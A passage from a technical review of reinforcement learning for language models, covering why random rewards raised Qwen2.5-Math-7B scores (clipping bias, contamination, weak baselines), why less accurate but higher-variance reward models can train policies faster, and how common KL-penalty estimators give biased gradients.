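Shao and colleagues switched off clipping in three ways: deleting it from the loss, enlarging each update to cover the whole batch, and shrinking the batch until it needed only one update. In the last two cases, the ratio is 1 at every update, so clipping never applies. Runs with clipping improved consistently across random seeds, while those without it showed no meaningful gain on average.

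The two controls that changed the batch made one-eighth as many updates, which would weaken any effect that builds up over many updates. Runs with clipping removed from the loss made the full number of updates, but their results varied enormously, and some reached high accuracy. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues therefore presented clipping bias as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, they gave it as the explanation.

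Oertell and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Two algorithms that don't clip, RLoo and REBEL, left its performance flat. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. These results are good evidence that the choice of algorithm matters, but they suggest that GRPO's bias doesn't reliably help.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the reverse of Shao and colleagues' result. With the same model and almost the same settings, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the tokens. Some runs with tighter clipping limits failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70% accuracy however tight the limit was.

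Chen and colleagues also bounded the size of the effect. For each response, they compared the unclipped sum of ρA over all tokens with the change that clipping at the upper limit makes to it. With their training settings, the unclipped sum is on average at least 17 times as large as the change. They conclude that clipping bias provides no meaningful learning signal.

The bound doesn't establish that conclusion by itself. Under random rewards the unclipped sum is noise, and its total over n independent responses grows in proportion to √n, while a constant bias grows in proportion to n. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise in one response would overtake the noise after about 17², or roughly 300, responses. A single batch in the main experiment contained 1,024 responses. The actual bias could be far smaller than the bound allows, but comparing average sizes can't show that it is negligible.

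The runs are stronger evidence. Clipping is neither necessary nor sufficient for the gain, since some models improved without it and some declined with it, but it might still make a gain more likely. Chen and colleagues warn that results from different groups aren't directly comparable, partly because this model is very sensitive to its prompt. They say Shao and colleagues did not ask for the final answer in a box, but the default prompt Shao and colleagues list does, so it isn't clear that the prompt explains the disagreement. Oertell and colleagues used a fifth of the learning rate, half the batch size and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, any of which could have changed the outcome.

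### Memorized test problems

A policy that becomes more confident will score higher if its most likely answers are already right. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) looked for evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2% on a benchmark released in May 2025, after the model's own release.

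To prevent the model from relying on memorized answers, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. They trained the Qwen model on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. Exact matches on long decimals are very rare, so their correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model's average score rose above its best-of-16 score before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Any small improvement on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones.

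This is the most direct test of the contamination explanation, and the result is consistent with it. But the new problems differ from MATH-500 in type as well as in being new. Long arithmetic leaves little room for choosing a better method, so a model that had improved by switching to a better method might also fail to gain on these problems. Newly written competition problems are a closer comparison. On the 2024 edition of the AIME, a difficult competition for high-school students, Shao and colleagues found gains of 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the models' release, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This pattern also fits memorization, although each edition has only 30 questions.

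Other observations fit it less well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, so it can't simply be reproducing memorized answers. It may have memorized methods instead. It stops writing code when the same problems are set in a new story.

The contamination explanation also needs a mechanism that makes the model produce memorized answers, and Wu and colleagues rely on clipping bias. They point out that correct answers to leaked problems tend to have very high probabilities, which clipping can only push higher, while a typical token in a ten-step arithmetic answer has a probability near 0.5 and usually stays within the clipping limits. If Chen and colleagues are right about clipping, the explanation needs a different mechanism, but the evidence that problems leaked doesn't depend on clipping.

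*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. The analysis treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. This criterion partly assumes the conclusion, because a model that had learned to reason better would also correctly answer some questions it had previously got wrong.

### A low starting score

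Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning in 2025, including the one by Shao and colleagues. Most of the papers reported a score for the model before reinforcement learning that was well below its official or standardized score. *Spurious Rewards*, a short review by Graphcore Research, puts the gap for Shao and colleagues' model at about 15 points (49.4% against 64.3%). Measured from the higher figure, random rewards gained 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2. However, these gains compare scores from two different test setups, and the trained models might also have scored higher under the setup that gave 64.3%.

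Shao and colleagues themselves provide some of the best evidence for this explanation. When they put a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text in the prompt, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8%. That is nearly as high as it reached after 300 steps with random rewards, and close to the 70% at which the successful runs by Chen and colleagues ended. This suggests that random rewards mostly bring out an ability the model already has.

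Formatting alone can't explain the rise. The placeholder text increased the share of responses from which a program could extract an answer only from 78.9% to 84.1%. Another prompt raised that share to 93.1%, but accuracy reached only 61.6%. The prompts must also have changed how the model worked on the problems.

### Entropy and stronger models

Chen and colleagues found a more consistent effect of clipping on entropy, the variety in a policy's responses. In their random-reward runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve whether entropy fell or rose, so lower entropy doesn't explain the gain either. In one run on harder problems, the policy became more deterministic and settled on poor answers.

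They also proved that random rewards can change a policy's entropy without any bias in the average gradient. For a policy with two possible answers, small unclipped updates lower entropy on average if the likelier answer has a probability below 0.824 and raise it if the probability is higher. Training can therefore change the policy on average even when the average gradient is zero, because the effects of equal random steps in opposite directions don't exactly cancel.

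Chen and colleagues propose *reward misalignment* as the explanation instead of clipping bias. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct. With correct rewards, each right response earns 0.5 more than the group's mean, for a total of 4. Assigning rewards by coin flip reduces this total by 4 on average, with a variance of 1. If 14 responses are correct, the average loss is only 1.75 and the variance 0.44. A more accurate model therefore loses less and trains more smoothly, which matches the steadier curves in their experiments.

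This explains the smooth training better than it explains the gain. The average loss always equals the original total, so correct responses receive nothing on average, however accurate the model is. The variance is also the same for 2 correct responses as for 14, so a model that is nearly always wrong should train as smoothly as one that is nearly always right.

Experiments support the prediction about stronger models. Random rewards improved QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger one. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't improve in the same way. Without clipping, the distilled Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed after about 150 steps when the gradients exploded. With clipping, the model made comparable gains and didn't collapse.

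Chen and colleagues take these results as proof that contamination can't explain the effect. The Llama result does support their conclusion, since Wu and colleagues had found little sign of memorization in the original Llama3.1-8B, though the distillation data could have added some. QwQ is weaker evidence because it comes from the same developer as the Qwen models. Chen and colleagues call both families uncontaminated because nobody had reported contamination in them, but they also write in one passage, perhaps by mistake, that the distilled model's base and teacher do show contamination.

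Another possible cause, which the paper doesn't rule out, is the distilled model's limit of 8,192 tokens per response. A model that learned to finish more often within that limit would score higher without reasoning any better. Response lengths before and after training would show whether this happened.

### What the correct reward added

None of these explanations covers every result. Contamination and a weak prompt together account well for the large gain first reported on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they don't easily explain the result for the distilled Llama model. Clipping bias exists in the two-action problem, but researchers still dispute its contribution to the language-model gains.

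The experiments show that a gain under a correct reward is not enough to tell how much a model learned from that reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards and 21.4 points when trained with coin-flip rewards. A researcher who ran only the first experiment could have credited the correct reward with all 29.1 points, nearly four times the 7.7-point difference between the runs. For the OLMo models, most of the gain depended on the correct reward. The same objective can therefore teach one model a lot and do little more than bring out existing habits in another, which is why the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using spurious rewards as a control.

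The 7.7 points don't reliably measure what the model learned from the reward, either. Code reasoning became more common under random rewards and stayed so. Under correct rewards, it became more common at first, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. On the new arithmetic problems, the model improved steadily only under the correct reward. A benchmark score can rise under both rewards despite these differences, so a claim that the model learned some behavior from a reward needs evidence about that behavior.

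### Lucky guesses under a correct reward

GRPO's normalization does no systematic harm when rewards are random, but it can matter when they are correct. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the size of the advantage. If a group has n₊ right responses and n₋ wrong ones, each right response has an advantage of √(n₋/n₊). In a group of 16, this is 1 when 8 responses are right and 3.87 when only one is. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. In large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes 2 arcsin(√p) for each prompt instead of p, the probability of a right answer.

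Giving extra weight to rare successes is useful if they come from good reasoning, but in a multiple-choice test they may be lucky guesses. Suppose a model solves a four-option question by reasoning 10% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. It will be right 32.5% of the time, and less than a third of its right answers will come from reasoning. Lucky guesses earn the same reward as reasoned answers, so training also reinforces whatever text preceded them. Wang and colleagues call the contribution from lucky guesses the *spurious advantage*.

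The problem extends beyond multiple-choice tests. In a common training set of about 7,400 mathematics problems, 56% have answers from a small set, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100. A model that always answered "2" would be right 2.7% of the time. But the most extreme weights should be uncommon on four-option questions, because a model that only guesses would get exactly one of 16 answers right about 5% of the time. The typical result is four right, which gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73.

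The proposed alternative, SignBalance, gives every right response the same advantage c and every wrong one −c × n₊/n₋, so the advantages still sum to zero. On a model with half a billion parameters, it raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks to 36.6%, from 34.2% with GRPO. Most of the improvement came from benchmarks with few possible answers, as the explanation predicts, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. The 6.3-point gain on SAT-Math amounts to only four questions, because each question is worth about 1.6 points. On a model with 3 billion parameters, the average gain over GRPO was one point.

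The weighting clearly affects what the model learns, but reducing the influence of lucky guesses may be only a small part of why SignBalance works. An intermediate version gave all responses an advantage of the same size, which removes the extra weight on rare successes, and it averaged 35.1%. Nearly two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from the balancing step, which makes the weight on wrong responses depend again on the numbers of right and wrong responses. With 15 right responses out of 16, the single wrong one has an advantage of −15c, compared with −3.87 under GRPO.

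## Reward models: less accurate ones that train better policies

Coin-flip rewards can raise a test score without teaching a model anything about the task. An inaccurate reward can also help by making training faster. In most of the earlier cases, a solver's error offset a flaw in the objective or the data. Here the designers accept a worse objective so that the solver gets closer to that objective's optimum in the steps available. This can produce a better policy, even if the more accurate objective would give better results with unlimited training.

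### Why a flat reward trains slowly

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as the gold reward. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that these distances matter for policy-gradient training. They define the *reward variance* for a prompt as the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses.

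Reward variance limits the size of the policy gradient. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable logit for each response y, and call the expected reward V. The gradient with respect to that logit is π(y)(r(y) − V), so the squared length of the full gradient is Σ π(y)²(r(y) − V)². No probability exceeds 1, so this is at most Σ π(y)(r(y) − V)², which is the reward variance. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the starting policy commonly produces, the objective is almost flat around that policy, even if the model ranks every pair correctly.

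For language models, the theorem bounds the time t that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount:

t ≥ c × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

The average is over the training prompts. The bound holds for increases in either proxy or gold reward, with or without a KL penalty. The constant c depends on the size of the increase, the penalty's weight, the maximum response length and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters during training. The proof assumes rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

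A variance a thousand times smaller therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer, if c stays the same. This is only a lower bound, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. *MMR1* (2025) proves a partial converse, that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. That improvement is in the training reward, which may not be the gold reward.

Razin and colleagues also proved that, for policies with a separate score for each response, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in gold reward. They showed that another model can misrank almost every pair and still train the policy quickly, because it gives the highest reward to one good response and much lower rewards to the rest. These are existence results, so they don't show how often real reward models behave this way.

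### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has two common responses and two rare ones. The narrow reward is the gold reward multiplied by 0.02, so it ranks every pair correctly. The misranking reward swaps the scores of the rare responses and leaves the common ones unchanged.

| Response | Initial probability | Gold reward | Narrow reward | Misranking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.9% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
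| B | 49.9% | −0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.1% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.012 | 1 |

The reward variance is 0.25 for the gold and misranking rewards and 0.0001 for the narrow one. Seven exact gradient steps of size 1 on either the gold or the misranking reward raise the policy's average gold reward from about 0 to 0.41. Seven steps on the narrow reward raise it only to 0.02, and reaching 0.41 takes nearly 400 steps.

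With unlimited steps and no KL penalty, the narrow reward leads the policy to C, which has a gold reward of 1, and the misranking reward leads it to D, which has 0.6. The objective gap is therefore 0 for the narrow reward and 0.4 for the misranking one. But after seven steps, the solver gap is 0.98 for the narrow reward and 0.19 for the misranking one, so the misranking reward is well ahead even though it is the worse objective. Multiplying the narrow reward by 50 would remove its disadvantage.

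### Proxies that beat the gold reward

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, an existing data set. They also made a flattened gold reward by multiplying its scores on half the prompts by 0.001, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt.

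| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They first scaled all the rewards to the same standard deviation across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a reward's variation that lies between responses to the same prompt. For the gold reward, that share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from some prompts scoring higher than others, which doesn't help training because the policy can't choose its prompts.

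The experiments used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training on the flattened gold reward raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. The gap was larger for a 1-billion-parameter model that had first been trained on UltraFeedback's preferred responses. With longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, as in other cases of overoptimization.

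Reward variance predicted the gain in proxy reward well, but it predicted the gain in gold reward less consistently. After one epoch, its correlation with the gold reward gain was 0.83 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and between 0.26 and 0.41 in three variations on a smaller model. Each correlation is based on six rewards, one of them deliberately flattened, so even the highest figure is uncertain.

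Four public reward models show more clearly that higher variance doesn't always train a better policy. With a fine-tuned Pythia-1B policy, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance, 0.549, and produced the largest gain in its own score. But it was the least accurate on the policy's responses and produced the smallest gain in gold reward, 0.108. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance, 0.405, and produced the largest gain in gold reward, 0.176, though the difference between it and one other model was within the noise. The best reward model also changed with the policy, which fits the theory, since variance depends on the responses the policy generates.

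### The accuracy paradox

Earlier experiments had suggested that the most accurate reward model is not always the best one to train on. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained three sizes of the T5 language model with PPO to answer factual questions. They used reward models saved at different points in training, with accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

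Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting. Reward variance could explain some of the results instead. For the smallest T5 model, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, but less variable scores on factuality.

The effect may also be smaller than it appears. The separate reward models used to evaluate the policies were only 70–78% accurate, hardly better than the best ones used for training. A search over many reward models and training lengths also tends to find its best result in the middle of the range, because there are more candidates there than at the top. Chen and colleagues stopped each run once its KL divergence passed a threshold, so they didn't test whether the most accurate reward models would have caught up with more training.

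Later work finds that the paradox depends heavily on how one measures accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that benchmark scores help identify poor reward models, but that all decent-to-good ones, scoring 49.8 to 68.5, led to similarly good policies under PPO. Policies performed significantly worse when their base model or training prompts differed from the reward model's.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested 17 reward models with GRPO. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark that matched the task, explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' ratings, while accuracy on a more general benchmark explained less than 10%. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy performance, but a score that also considered the reward model's stated reasons had a correlation of at least 0.92. On one of the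 benchmarks, the reward models' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range to predict much from. Some of the paradox therefore seems to come from benchmarks that test the wrong responses or give credit for right answers with wrong reasons.

### Errors that steer training past a mediocre answer

Training can be slow even when the reward's variance is high at first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, considers a mediocre response that is much more common than the best one. In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Training on these correct rewards first concentrates the policy on the mediocre response, so the variance collapses and progress stalls. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the policy moves directly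 toward the best one.

In this setting, the correct reward has the higher variance at the start, so initial variance would wrongly predict that it trains the policy faster. Let p be the best response's initial probability. Shang and colleagues proved that training takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the correct reward and at most on the order of 1/p with the wrong one. The difference in time grows without limit as p shrinks, but the guaranteed ratio grows slowly, increasing only about 2.9 times when the best response becomes a million times rarer.

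They also tested a case in which the exact reward can work better. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. The exact reward gave 1 for meeting both, and the proxy gave 0.5 for each. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the proxy could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the exact reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. With some other pairs of constraints, the proxy succeeded where the exact reward failed, so neither reward is always better.

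In a broader test with 13 reward models and four language models, Shang and colleagues measured accuracy without counting the errors that their theory classes as harmless. This adjusted accuracy usually correlated better with the gain in gold reward, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Telling speed from regularization

A less accurate reward could win because it trains faster or because its errors regularize the policy. The two explanations predict different results:

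| Test | If the inexact reward is only faster | If the inexact reward regularizes |
|---|---|---|
| Train for longer | The exact reward catches up | The exact reward stays behind |
| Rescale the exact reward | It catches up sooner | It ends no better |
| Compare policies at the same KL | The exact reward does at least as well | The inexact reward does better |

Razin and colleagues compared the proxy that beat the gold reward with training directly on the gold reward, and they judged both by gold reward on the training prompts. Apart from the KL penalty, there was no objective or sampling gap for the proxy's errors to offset, so its lead must have come from unfinished training. Consistent with this, at a given level of gold reward, policies trained with accurate rewards had typically moved less far from the starting policy, as measured by KL. Best-of-n provides a further check because it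 uses only the ranking of the responses, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for it, however narrow the reward's spread.

The experiments only partly tested longer training. The proxy led the gold reward early in training, but the runs ended after six epochs, or three passes over the prompts, which is too short to establish where the flattened reward would have ended up.

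Rescaling is harder to interpret. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends, but they used the Adam optimizer, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. A constant factor therefore mostly cancels, except that it changes the relative weight of the KL penalty. They also tried giving every reward model the same average variance, and the pattern largely held. This suggests that the spread of variance over prompts matters as well as the average. No single factor can repair the flattened reward, because the rewards on half of its prompts need to be multiplied by 1,000 and the rest don't.

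GRPO does rescale the rewards for each prompt separately, so it would cancel the factor of 0.001. Apart from the KL penalty, the flattened reward would then produce almost the same updates as the gold reward. Razin and colleagues used GRPO only with the public reward models, and the results were mixed. For a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one reward model produced a gain of 0.320 under RLOO, while the other three produced gains of 0.274 to 0.280. Under GRPO, all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290. For Pythia-1B, large differences remained under GRPO.

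Rescaling can also fail for a reason unrelated to regularization. If a reward model's scores are noisy and close together, dividing by their spread amplifies the noise too. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved results with a learned reward and made little difference with exact rewards for mathematics. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also used exact rewards for mathematics, and found that the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no clear difference at 7 billion.

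*ReDit* (2025) cites the variance theorem as the reason to add random noise to accurate pass-or-fail rewards, and reports faster training and better performance. But random noise doesn't separate good responses from bad ones, and it adds nothing to the average policy gradient, so the theorem doesn't explain the gain.

Random errors can also slow training without changing where it ends. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled GRPO with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. In their model, the policy still converges to right answers, only more slowly, as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers more often, training makes the policy worse. In their experiments on Python programming, the change occurred at the predicted point. The model treats all wrong answers alike, though, so it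 leaves out errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

Nobody appears to have run the full test, which would train policies on the gold reward and on a higher-variance proxy, with and without rescaling for each prompt, until they level off. Even if the policy trained on the gold reward never caught up, that wouldn't prove that the proxy regularizes. Shang and colleagues showed that training on the correct reward may never reach the best response when raising the probability of a mediocre response lowers that of the best one. The proxy's advantage would then be permanent but would still come from the path that training takes.

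## The KL penalty: a case where the unbiased gradient wins

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective has an exact formula, but evaluating it for a language model would take far too long, so training programs estimate it from samples. One popular method gives the right penalty on average but the wrong gradient. In most experiments so far, training with the correct gradient has produced better models.

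### Two estimates of one divergence

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, so programs estimate it by averaging log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over a few responses sampled from the policy. They usually compute an estimate for each token and add these up.

For a sampled token, let r be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. (This r is a ratio, not a reward.) The two common estimates are

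- K1 = −log r
- K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 applies the definition to a single sample. K3 adds r − 1, which averages zero because the reference policy's probabilities add up to one. Both estimates are therefore unbiased. Suppose the next token can only be A or B:

| Sampled token | Policy | Reference | r | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.916 | 0.584 |
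| Average over the policy | | | 1 | 0.193 | 0.193 |

K1 is negative for B, although a KL divergence never is. K3 is never negative, and its variance in this example is an eighth of K1's. If you only want to know how far the policy has moved, K3 is the better choice.

### Half of a gradient

Training also needs to know how the penalty changes with the policy's parameters. Write K for either estimate. A change in the policy alters the value of K for each response, and it also alters how often each response occurs. The product rule gives one term for each effect:

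∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K ∇log π].

Putting K in the loss produces only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed. Subtracting K from the reward produces only the second, because the policy gradient treats the reward as a constant. Each placement gives the correct gradient only if the term it omits is zero.

For K1, the first term is the average of ∇log π, which is zero, so K1 gives the right gradient in the reward and contributes only noise in the loss. For K3, neither term is zero in general. The next table gives the average gradient in the example with respect to the log-odds of A. A positive number means gradient descent moves the policy back toward the reference.

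| Estimate | In the loss | In the reward | Both (the true gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| K3 | 0.300 | −0.078 | 0.222 |

Using K3 in the reward gives a penalty gradient with the wrong sign here, which pushes the policy further from the reference. K3 is larger for B, the token that the policy has already made rarer, so subtracting K3 from the reward discourages B even more. With other probabilities, the sign can be right.

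Using K3 in the loss does pull the policy back toward the reference, but with the gradient of a different penalty. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) showed that for a single choice this penalty is the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), instead of the intended reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). They call the regularizing effect incidental because it comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which is there to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the KL estimate unbiased but multiplies the strength of the penalty by the same constant. With a constant of zero, K3 becomes K1 and the penalty disappears.

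The two divergences lead to different policies once there is a reward R to maximize. The exact solution under the forward KL is βπ_ref/(λ − R), where λ is set so that the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example, the overrated answer has a reference probability of 1% and one extra point of reward. With β = 0.5, the intended penalty gives this answer a probability of 7%, and the forward KL gives it 51%. With β = 0.1, the intended penalty gives it 99.6%, and the forward KL gives it 90%. At the same β, the forward KL can therefore restrict the policy less or more than the intended penalty does.

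A loss computed token by token introduces a further error when responses have many tokens, because it ignores how each token affects the divergence of later ones. Tang and Munos point out that the gradient of K3 in the loss then doesn't match that of any standard divergence between whole responses.

### The four placements in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four placements on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on the MATH problems with a reward for correct final answers and penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. They made one update per batch so that clipping and reused samples could not affect the results.

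K1 in the loss should behave like training without a penalty. Some Qwen runs did, but others became unstable, as did the Llama runs at all but one weight. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra noise caused the instability. When they made four updates per batch, every Qwen run collapsed. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every weight in both models, which they attribute to its high bias and variance. The wrong sign in the two-token example suggests how such a collapse could reinforce itself, since tokens are penalized more as they become rare.

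The other two placements were stable. The table gives the average accuracy after 250 steps with β = 0.05. MATH² is a set of harder mathematics problems, and the last three tests contain college-level science questions.

| Test | Qwen, K1 in reward | Qwen, K3 in loss | Llama, K1 in reward | Llama, K3 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.0% | 61.3% | 48.1% | 41.9% |
| MATH² | 36.4% | 33.7% | 22.6% | 19.3% |
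| Physics | 50.8% | 42.9% | 67.1% | 61.5% |
| Chemistry | 43.1% | 37.3% | 51.6% | 51.2% |
| Biology | 64.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% | 78.7% |

K1 in the reward was ahead on every test. Qwen gained most outside mathematics, and Llama, in relative terms, within it.

In a control run, Shah and colleagues tested whether the missing half of the gradient was to blame. They put K3 in both the loss and the reward, which restores the true gradient, and trained Qwen for 150 steps with β = 0.1. Accuracy on biology was 59%, compared with 44% for K3 in the loss alone and 52% for K1 in the reward. Restoring the missing term made little difference on MATH-500, where the three scores were 60%, 59% and 61%.

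These comparisons hold β fixed, but the same β can restrain the policy by different amounts. Larger weights lowered accuracy in these experiments, so K3 in the loss might have done worse because it acted as a stronger penalty. The Qwen scores fit this explanation well. K1 in the reward at β = 0.1 scored 61.4% on MATH-500 and 51.7% on biology, almost the same as K3 in the loss at β = 0.05, and the two were within two points of each other on all five tests. The Llama scores fit less well, because K1 at the larger weight still led by 4.3 points on MATH-500 but trailed by 3.6 in chemistry. No single conversion between the weights therefore works for every test.

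Policies trained with K1 in the reward also had lower entropy, which is unsurprising because the forward KL penalizes a policy heavily for dropping responses that the reference gives. Shah and colleagues scored randomly sampled answers, and a less varied policy makes fewer random errors. Scoring the models with greedy decoding would show how much of their lead in performance this explains. The researchers say that their measurements of entropy and forward KL don't directly account for the difference in performance.

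The asynchronous experiments give another reason to doubt that bias is the explanation. There, the policy learns from responses that its older versions wrote, and none of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient. K1 in the reward still beat K3 in the loss on every test, for example by 66.4% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

### Why the biased form became standard

Schulman (2020) presented K3 in *Approximating KL Divergence* as a way to estimate the divergence from samples with little variance. He started from ½(log r)², now called K2, which is slightly biased, and then showed how to remove the bias. Early RLHF systems subtracted K1 from the reward. GRPO's designers moved the penalty into the loss and used K3, and other projects copied the design. In *Rethinking KL Regularization In RLHF*, Liu, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) think that principles for estimating a value may have guided the choice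 of K3, although the term's role in a loss is to supply a gradient.

The mistake is also easy to miss, because it hardly matters while the policy stays near the reference. K3 in the loss multiplies ∇log π by 1 − r, whereas the correct multiplier is −log r. These are nearly equal when r is 0.95 (0.050 and 0.051), but far apart when r is 10 (−9 and −2.3). On the project's web page, Liu and colleagues describe K3 in the loss as a first-order approximation of the correct version.

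Experiments show the same dependence on distance. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001. K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL, a comparison the Qwen and Llama results above don't include. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL directly. These two policies started far apart, and the correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily while K3 in the loss made little progress.

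K2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but it gives the correct gradient when placed in the loss, since the derivative of ½(log r)² is −log r times ∇log π. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the estimates on diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many tokens together. In the loss, K2 was stable, K3 produced gradient spikes, and K1 failed to restrain the policy's drift. The method uses ratios for whole responses, and these ratios can be enormous. If the reference makes each of 200 tokens 1.05 times as likely as the policy does, r for the response is about 17,000, while log r is only 9.8.

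*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same results for the gradients of all three estimates in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) presents a corrected K3 that reports K3's value but passes K2's gradient to the optimizer, so engineers can monitor a low-variance estimate without training on its faulty gradient. Even K2's gradient becomes biased when a program reuses responses from an older policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the weights each form of the penalty needs in that case.

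Many recent recipes avoid the problem by removing the penalty. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods k1 k2 k3 in RLHF* mentions DAPO, a successor to GRPO, as one of them. Shah and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B learned to predict program inputs and outputs best without a penalty. For tasks with checkable answers, K1 in the reward may therefore be the better form of a penalty that training doesn't need. The penalty was still useful in Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, where either stable form prevented the instability that occurred without it.

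A researcher who finds that GRPO works better without its KL term has tested K3 in the loss, so the result may not hold for the reverse KL in the stated objective. Testing that objective requires a run with the correct gradient.

### Better value estimates in VinePPO

A second case concerns the reward part of the update. To assign credit for a correct answer to individual steps of a solution, PPO trains a *value network*, which predicts the expected reward from any point in an unfinished response. A step's advantage is the predicted value after it minus the predicted value before it. If the predictions are biased, PPO rewards the wrong steps.

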